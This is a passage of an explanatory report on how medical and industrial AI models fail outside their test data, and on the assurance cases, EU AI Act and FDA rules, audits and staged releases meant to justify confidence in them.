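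Finding such groups is still difficult. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that comparing patients by recorded characteristics can't reveal failures caused by image properties that nobody recorded. Grouping images by a model's own representation can also miss these failures, because networks learn during training to ignore many of those properties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another method for finding subgroups when records are incomplete.

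Drains still seem to affect newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) studied MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. However, the first figure appears to compare patients with drains only with each other, in which case recognising a drain would not raise it. The researchers found other signs of a shortcut in how the model's confidence changed from layer to layer.

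### The sepsis model at new hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, built a model to predict sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then measured an AUC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Alerting on 18% of stays at random would have missed 82% of them. Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

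The AUC was lower partly because the hospital was new and partly because the Michigan team evaluated the model differently. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from University of Michigan IHPI, reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out predictions made after doctors had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic's model had partly learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which is of little help with cases they overlook.

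*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external evaluations of the original model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. All four health systems had adjusted the model first, so the study doesn't show how well it works without local data.

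The threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of these cases. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the model in August 2025.

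### Small faults that spread through a project

Some failures begin with data problems that arise long before anyone trains a model. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries about projects in areas such as health, farming and conservation. It uses the term "data cascade" for a data problem that causes further problems later. Of the practitioners interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project.

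One team in India trained a model on records of past poaching to predict where poachers would strike next. Patrollers disputed the predictions, and the team discovered that its data left out most of the attacks. Patrols that followed the model could have gone to the wrong places and left other areas open to poachers. In another project, a model trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed when images had specks of dust on them.

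Contact with the physical world was the most common cause of cascades, affecting 55% of those interviewed. Cameras moved in the wind, sensors drifted and lenses got dirty. Some of these problems took two or three years to appear. Limited knowledge of the subject affected 43%, conflicting incentives 32% and poor documentation 21%. One US team lost four months of medical robotics data after collaborators changed the format without understanding how the data would be used.

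The 92% is not an estimate of how many AI projects fail. The researchers recruited interviewees partly through personal contacts and relied on the interviewees' memories. The interviews do show how a fault can pass from one stage to the next without anyone checking it.

Pedersen and colleagues recently found errors in the drain labels they used. Non-experts had marked drains on X-rays with pneumothorax, and other researchers had trained a network on those marks to label the remaining X-rays. When Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the images the network had labelled, three labelled "no drain" showed one. They also found a skull X-ray in PadChest labelled with lung diseases, and wrong patient ages in the NIH collection.

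### Changed lamps and parts in factories

Controlled tests have produced similar failures on industrial images. The gearbox models described earlier did much worse on unfamiliar types of part. On MVTec AD 2, varying the lighting reduced one method's already low score for cans to almost zero, although its average score across all products fell only slightly.

Factory staff may also mistake a failing model for an improving process. In the earlier example, an alarm threshold of 16 rejected 13 good castings per 10,000 and missed 16% of defects. Suppose the lamp ages and every casting's anomaly score falls by 2 points. The system then rejects fewer than one good casting a day, which looks like progress, but it misses 31% of defects. If a new supplier's metal instead raised every score by 2 points, the system would reject 228 good castings a day and staff would notice at once.

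The foundry might learn of the extra misses only when customers return broken pumps, perhaps months later. Neither the gearbox study nor the lighting test follows defects that far, so they don't show how often a model's mistakes reach customers.

Manufacturers have good reasons not to publish cases in which an inspection model failed. A foundry that admits its model passed cracked castings could lose its customer and face a lawsuit, and publishing the details risks exposing trade secrets. The supplier of the inspection system also has a reputation to protect. Public recall notices for cars and other products usually describe the faulty part, not the inspection that missed it.

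### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a fuller public record because the FDA publishes their recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled, many more than once. Of the 182 recalls, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

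That route, called 510(k), requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not to test it on new patients. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, about half of AI devices had a reported clinical study at approval, and a quarter were explicitly reported to have had none. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* makes a stronger criticism in its title.

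Lee and colleagues calculated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without reported clinical validation, after allowing for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later found a weaker link between the lack of a clinical study and recall. It examined 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for many other characteristics, it estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. For devices whose study information was missing, the adjusted risk was 1.39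 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

One likely reason for the change is that 12.1% of devices combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Hardware can overheat or break no matter how well anyone tested the AI. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, so it may understate a real one.

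Neither study can show that clinical testing prevents recalls, because careful companies may both test more and build better devices. Widely used devices also give people more chances to notice a fault, which may be why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. If nobody notices that a model misses a rare disease, it may never be recalled.

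### Would more data have prevented these failures?

To remove the pneumonia shortcut, Zech and colleagues needed consistently labelled X-rays from more hospitals. They already had more than 150,000 X-rays, and adding more from the same two hospitals would not have removed it. Privacy rules and local procedures make it slow to add hospitals. Pooling data on a rare disease can also create a shortcut if one specialist centre supplies most of the cases. If the shared files don't record which hospital each image came from, the developer can't check for the shortcut by calculating results for each hospital separately.

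Scarcity contributed more directly to the weak result on subtle hip fractures. With only 38 examples, a team has little to train a model on and, as the previous section explained, cannot measure its miss rate precisely. In the chest drain case, the X-rays existed, but nobody had recorded which ones showed drains until a radiologist went back and looked.

That check was possible only because the images were still available. A developer who learns of a hidden subgroup after a data permit expires may be unable to re-examine the old test because of the European Health Data Space's deletion rule. Missing patient details can prevent such checks even before the data are deleted. Fewer than a third of the clinical studies of FDA-approved AI devices reported data by sex, and only a quarter covered age groups. Privacy law may explain some gaps, but age and sex are usually easy to record and share,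 so many of these studies could probably have reported them.

Epic developed the original sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, so a small dataset was not the problem. More records using the same definition of sepsis would have repeated the same error. A shortage of data may limit the second version more, because each hospital has to adjust it locally. At MetroHealth's rate of 2.2%, a hospital with 5,000 visits a year would see only about 110 cases.

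The alerts also fitted poorly into doctors' work, which better data would not have fixed. In Michigan, the original model caught 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them got antibiotics in time anyway. It flagged nearly 7,000 hospital stays, or 38 for each of the 183 patients whose treatment it might have speeded up. The second version still needs 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

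A good model can also do harm when people trust it too much. Suppose an inspector misses 30% of defects and a model misses 16%. If both check every casting and their mistakes are independent, only about 5% of defects get past them. If the inspector instead accepts whatever the model passes, the miss rate rises to 16%. Testing the model alone can't detect this problem, however many defects the test contains. Detecting it requires a trial of people working with the model, as in the Swedish mammography study.

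## What assurance do regulators and safety engineers ask for?

The developer of the sepsis model in the previous section reported a good score, but the model did much worse in Michigan. A test score alone therefore doesn't satisfy safety engineers. They want assurance, which means evidence and argument to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claim, argument and evidence

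Engineers write this reasoning down in an assurance case. It starts with a claim, such as "no more than one cracked impeller in a million reaches a customer". The engineers then give evidence, which might be test results and inspection records, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. They break a large claim into smaller ones until they can test each one directly. British law made such cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

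An ordinary test report usually lacks an argument for why its results show that the system is safe. If a model caught all 50 cracks in a test, someone still has to argue that future cracks will resemble those 50, that inspectors labelled them correctly, and that the lamp over the production line will stay as bright as it was during the test. Engineers use the term "assurance deficit" for a step in the argument that nobody can support.

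An assurance case can also give false comfort. A British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork. A case is more useful if the people preparing it look for reasons the claim might be false and someone independent checks their work.

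### The foundry's case in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of an assurance case that covers a machine-learning model. Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. Each of its six stages produces a claim with its own argument and evidence. The foundry could apply them like this:

1. **Scope.** Work out what the model must achieve for the whole system to be safe. If 100 castings in a million are cracked and nothing else checks them, the model may miss at most 1% of cracks.
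2. **Requirements.** Turn that into something testable, including the conditions. The model must miss fewer than 1% of cracks above a stated length, at any position on the impeller and within a stated range of lamp brightness.
3. **Data.** Set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and check the data against them. Keep separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for the final verification.
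4. **Learning.** Train the model, record the reasons for the main design choices, and test it on the developers' own test set.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on data that the developers have not seen, preferably with different people in charge.
6. **Deployment.** Install the model on the line, test it with the real camera and lamp, and plan what happens when it fails.

If a stage fails, the team goes back to an earlier one. With 50 cracked castings, the foundry's case has several gaps:

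| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses fewer than 1% of cracks | It caught all 50 in the test | The miss rate could be as high as 5.8% |
| One casting in 10,000 is cracked | Inspection records | If inspectors miss 30% of cracks, the real figure is 1.4 in 10,000 |
| Future cracks will resemble the test cracks | The foundry collected them over 50 days | They may all come from one metal supplier |
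| The model works on the line | A trial with the installed camera | The lamp was new |

The effects of the first two gaps multiply. If 143 castings in a million are cracked and the model misses 5.8% of them, about eight cracked impellers in a million reach customers instead of one. There is no figure for the last two gaps. Collecting another 250 cracked castings would take 250 days and close only the first gap, although a longer collection period would probably also bring in metal from other suppliers.

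### The hospital's case

Suppose a hospital wants a model that moves chest X-rays with a possible pneumothorax to the top of the radiologists' queue. The hospital might claim that the model flags at least 95% of untreated cases among adults in its emergency department. The developer has tested the model on 300 cases from five other hospitals. As in the NIH test set described earlier, 80% of those patients already had a chest drain, so only 60 cases were untreated and relevant to the claim.

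| AMLAS stage | Claim | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A miss delays the diagnosis but doesn't prevent it, because a radiologist reads every X-ray | Nobody has measured how long unflagged X-rays wait |
| Requirements | A 95% target is strict enough | It may hide a much lower rate for small, faint cases |
| Data | The labels are right | Only a few patients had a CT scan to confirm the diagnosis |
| Learning | The model does not rely on chest drains | Few training cases lack a drain |
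| Verification | The model misses no more than 5% | It missed 3 of the 60, so the rate could be 12% |
| Deployment | The model will work at this hospital | Good results at five hospitals still allow up to 45% of hospitals to have bad ones |

The developer could truthfully report a result on 300 cases, and a buyer might not notice that most of them are irrelevant to the claim. Writing down the claim first makes the irrelevant cases harder to overlook.

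### What Article 10 requires

The EU AI Act makes much of the work on data compulsory for high-risk systems. According to *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026), the central rule of Article 10 is that training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also suit the place and setting in which people will use the system. Providers have to document where the data came from and how they labelled and cleaned them, look for biases, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

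Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases or maximum error rate. A developer with 60 relevant cases can argue that they are sufficiently representative for a narrow use, and a regulator can disagree. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, point out that engineers usually try to maximise measured accuracy, whereas the law requires enough accuracy for the purpose. They also see a conflict between Article 10's requirement for complete data and the GDPR's rule against collecting more personal data than necessary. For example, a patient's occupation might help show that a dataset is representative, but the developer has to justify collecting it.

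### When the rules start

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The high-risk rules will now apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, but only if the law requires an outside body to assess the device before sale, as it does for most diagnostic software.

The European Commission also has until August 2027 to specify where medical device law, or another sector's law, already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. It can then limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 10. Developers of diagnostic models therefore don't yet know exactly what they will have to do in 2028.

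A device already on the market before that date is exempt from the new rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same model are exempt too. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. These exemptions could discourage data-centric work, because a developer that finds a thousand wrong labels in 2029 may hesitate to retrain the model if regulators might treat the new version as a significant change and apply all the rules to it.

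Machinery has been moved out of the AI Act's main system and into the separate Machinery Regulation. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, describes this as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must also apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 10, and its rules on quality management, monitoring and incident reports. A maker of industrial robots should therefore have similar duties under the Machinery Regulation. Until specific standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can follow those written for the AI Act.

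### Why quality inspection usually falls outside

AI built into a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control, efficiency or convenience, but under the next paragraph the exclusion doesn't apply if the system's failure would endanger health and safety.

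A camera that stops a press when a worker's hand comes too close is a safety component, but a model that rejects scratched leather or badly printed shavers is not, because its mistakes only cost money.

The foundry's crack detector is a harder case, since a broken impeller could injure somebody. It would probably still fall outside the high-risk rules, even though safety is one reason for using it. The detector is a component of an inspection machine that stays in the factory, not of the impeller or the pump, and such machines rarely need an outside assessment. The provider decides the intended purpose, so a supplier might be tempted to describe any crack detector as ordinary quality control. The paragraph on dangerous failures is meant to limit this.

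The foundry still has reasons to build an assurance case. Its customer can require one by contract, and the contract can set a maximum miss rate, which Article 10 does not. An injured person can sue. Makers of aircraft and car parts must also follow their own industry's rules.

### From legal words to measurements

A developer has to turn "representative" and "complete" into checks on actual data. For medicine, Daniel Schwabe and colleagues at Germany's national metrology institute proposed the METRIC framework in 2024. They screened 5,408 publications, kept 120 and derived 15 dimensions of data quality in five groups:

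- **Measurement process:** errors by devices and people, missing values, and how credible the source is.
- **Timeliness:** whether the data are recent enough.
- **Representativeness:** whether the data cover enough kinds of patient and source, in enough depth, with a suitable balance of classes.
- **Informativeness:** for example, whether a gap means something, as when a blood test is missing because the doctor thought the patient was healthy.
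- **Consistency:** whether the data follow the same rules and have similar distributions throughout.

METRIC is a useful checklist. A developer who applied it to the pneumothorax data might well ask how many patients had a chest drain. But it covers only training data for medical AI and includes no thresholds for acceptable data.

International standards define numerical measures of data quality. Jung and colleagues, three of whom also worked on METRIC, report that hardly anyone uses these measures because the standards leave out details needed to calculate them. For example, one measure is the share of values that are "syntactically accurate", but the standard doesn't explain how to decide which values qualify. The researchers implemented 20 of the measures in free software that can learn the missing details, such as a variable's normal range, from clean reference data. In their tests, scores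 fell as they added more errors to the data. The software checks tables, so it can't detect a mislabelled X-ray from the image, and a project with 60 cases may not have any clean reference data.

Article 10 does not specify which measure of completeness to use, and different measures can give very different results. Suppose each patient record has 50 values and 2% of all values are missing at random. Then 98% of the values are present, but only about 36% of the patients have complete records.

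Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine-learning products. The most common unsolved problems were missing critical values (43%), poor documentation (41%), privacy (37%), incorrect values (33%) and bias (30%). About two-thirds of respondents said they fill in missing values. This can be reasonable in training data, but a test set full of such estimates may be easier for a model than real records. When asked why they work on data quality, 68% mentioned its effect on model performance.

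Teams that worked on fair representation were more likely to report problems with bias (correlation 0.58). The researchers warn against concluding that the work fails, since teams probably start it where they already see a problem. About 37% of respondents wanted tools that validate data automatically, and nearly as many wanted tools with built-in support for legal compliance.

The survey does not show how many teams meet the legal requirements. Wang and colleagues avoided asking because people might not answer honestly. They recruited respondents through their own contacts and online groups, and nearly 30% worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Small manufacturers may have worse problems. Recruitment also began in November 2024, long before the duties in Article 10 were due to apply.

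### What the FDA recommends

In the United States, the most detailed recommendations on data for medical AI are still a draft, FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published in January 2025. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* gave the final version second-tier priority, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will not be binding, and companies may use another approach that meets the law.

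Under the recommendations, developers may clean their training data but should process test data only in ways that match real use. A team that deleted every disputed X-ray from its test set would have trouble justifying that. If clinicians' readings are the reference standard, developers should report how many clinicians took part, how much they disagreed and what happened to unclear cases. Developers should also set the success criteria before the test and disclose any difference between the version they tested and the version they sell. For a device that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a comparison of doctors' performance with and without it.

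The draft suggests that three or more separate test sites in different US regions may be appropriate. Three sites are much better than one, but they prove little about the rest of the country. If a model does well at all three, as many as 63% of hospitals could still have unacceptable results.

The recommendations on patient groups are also modest. Developers should report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, but a group has to be large enough to support a statistical conclusion only if they make a specific claim about it. As with the patients under 40 in the earlier example, a good result for a small group may prove little. Requiring larger groups would give better evidence but could keep devices for rare diseases off the market.

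Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, put the basic demand more strongly at a conference. According to MedTech Dive, she said developers are required to train algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients, and should validate them in those patients. Generative AI devices may get their own rules, and in August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

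### Retraining under a plan agreed in advance

A developer that corrects its labels or receives scans from a new hospital will want to retrain its model. In the past, a significant change to a medical device usually required another application to the FDA. A developer can avoid this by describing the changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI on 4 December 2024 and published the final version on 18 August 2025, according to Yoo (2025).

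The plan has three parts: a description of the changes the developer intends to make, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For retraining, the second part covers how the developer will collect and label new data, when it will retrain, what score the new version must reach, and how users will learn of the update. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a company with such a plan can update its device without a new application for each covered change. The Congressional Research Service adds in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* that, for a device with full premarket approval, this holds only if the device remains safe and effective. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider planned at the first assessment.

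These plans suit data-centric AI, since the model can improve every time the data do. But each update is another chance for a bad version to pass. Suppose the plan allows release if a new version catches at least 95 of 100 new test cases. A version that really catches only 90% passes about 6% of the time. If the developer tries ten such versions, each on 100 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 45%. The rule also often rejects good versions, since one that really catches 95% fails nearly four times in ten.

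The test also uses 100 new cases for each version, which a project on a rare disease doesn't have. Such a project can reuse a sealed test set if it limits what it learns from each attempt, but the result then supports a weaker claim. To address this, the FDA can limit the number of updates or require more cases for each one when it reviews the plan.

### Deleting data and auditing results

Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use data on ethnic origin to look for bias, but forbids access by other parties and requires providers to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. These restrictions conflict with the needs of an independent auditor, who must have access to the data and time to examine them.

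Suppose a provider finds that its pneumothorax model misses 12 of 60 cases in one ethnic group. It retrains the model, which now misses 6 of the 60, the same rate as in other groups. The provider records that it has corrected the bias and deletes the data on ethnic origin. Two years later, an auditor can use the counts in the report to calculate that the miss rate is probably between 4% and 21%, but can't check whether the labels were right, whether the 60 images came from 60 different patients, or whether the provider dropped awkward cases before counting.

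The Act also seems to conflict with itself. For medical devices, it gives the outside assessor access to training and test data where the assessment requires it. This specific power may override the ban in Article 4a, or the ban may cover only ordinary business partners, but the Act doesn't settle either point. Even if the assessor has a right of access, it is useless once the provider has deleted the data.

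The conflict is limited because Article 4a covers only the special-category data that a provider uses under it. The X-rays need a separate legal basis, which may let the provider keep them and show them to an assessor. But the record of which patients belong to which group is deleted, and without it nobody can repeat the comparison.

Under the deletion rule, a provider that corrects a bias must delete the data at once, while one that finds no bias may keep them until the retention period ends. As a side effect, evidence about models that had a known problem is deleted first.

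The simplest remedy is to involve the auditor before the data are deleted. The auditor writes the analysis, and the provider runs it on its own computers and releases only the counts. This lets somebody independent choose the method, but the auditor still has to trust that the provider ran the analysis on the right data. It also doesn't help with doubts that arise after the deletion.

Hospitals could instead keep ethnic origin in their own patient records, if they lawfully hold it there for other reasons, while the provider keeps the X-rays under random codes. For a later audit, each hospital matches the codes to its records and reports how many cases in each group the model missed. This seems the best option under the current law, because it allows a repeat test without a central list of patients' ethnic origin and diagnoses. Some patients' ethnic origin would still be unrecorded, and some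 counts would still be very small. Legislators could also let a public body hold a sealed copy for audits, though a leak would be very serious.

### What can make up for weak evidence?

When a team can't collect enough cases to support its claim, it can make a narrower one. The hospital could use the model only for adults, only on the types of X-ray machine it was tested on, and only to reorder the queue. With that last limit, the model can't cause a patient's X-ray to go unread. But narrowing the permitted use excludes people who might benefit, and using the model only for adults produces no evidence about how well it works for children.

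Referring uncertain cases to a person can help too, as it did in the dengue study described earlier. But a model that was not trained on a certain kind of crack may pass, with full confidence, a part that has one, and that part would not be referred.

An independent safeguard is often the strongest measure. The foundry could spin every impeller faster than its working speed, which should break the cracked ones. If the model and the spin test each catch all 50 cracked castings, the upper limit on each one's miss rate is 5.8%. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss at most 0.34% of cracks. Even if 143 castings in a million were cracked, fewer than one of those would reach a customer, which meets the original target without waiting another 250 days.

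That result holds only if the two checks' misses are unrelated. The 50 castings can't prove this, since neither check missed any. If both the camera and the spin test miss the smallest cracks, the combined miss rate could still be near 5.8%. The foundry therefore needs an engineering argument that the misses are unrelated, for example that a crack's visibility depends on its surface, while the casting's strength depends on the crack's depth. The argument would be much weaker for two cameras with the same training data. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the confidence that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

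Monitoring can provide the evidence that was missing at the start, but it is slow for rare defects. Suppose one casting in 10,000 is cracked and the model misses 5.8% of those. If inspectors recheck 100 random castings a day from those the model passed, they will find a missed crack about once every five years. It is much quicker to put castings with known cracks on the line and see whether the model catches them. This would reveal a failing lamp within days, though not a new type of crack. The FDA draft recommends that manufacturers plan such monitoring before they apply. In the EU, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027, after the 2026 regulation dropped plans for a compulsory one.

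### Staged release: the Utah acne pilot

In a staged release, a system starts under close supervision, which is reduced as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

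The table shows the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors, at 95% confidence. The sample of 20 a week is an illustrative assumption.

| Stage | Patients reviewed | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each prescription | 100 | 3.0% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 0.75% |
| Both stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 14% |
| Fifty weekly samples | 1,000 | 0.3% |

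The first stage protects patients directly, because the physician can stop a wrong prescription. But even if it produces no errors, it can't rule out an error rate of nearly 3%, so about 12 of the next 400 patients could get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. After 500 patients without an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170. A single error among the 500 would raise that limit to 0.9%.

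These figures hold only if the physician notices every error. If reviewers spot only 70% of errors, finding none in 500 patients supports an upper limit of 0.85% on the error rate. Reviewers who see the AI's choice first may be inclined to agree with it. They also can't detect errors that depend on information missing from the file, such as an allergy the patient forgot to mention.

The limits are much higher for small groups. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant and the AI treats all of them correctly, its error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 26%. A fixed rule that sends every pregnant patient to a doctor would be safer than waiting for enough cases.

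Weekly samples have a different purpose, which is to detect changes. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, a sample of 20 would contain at least one error 64% of the time, so reviewers would probably notice within two or three weeks. If the rate rose to only 1%, the first error would take five or six weeks to appear on average, and one error might not alarm anybody. Combining 50 weekly samples gives a limit of 0.3% only if the system and its patients stay the same all year. After a major update, it would make sense to review every prescription again for a while.

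The schedule seems reasonable for acne creams, since most mistakes would cause irritation or delay and a doctor can correct them. For a blood thinner, an error rate of one in 170 could kill people, so 500 patients would be far too few.
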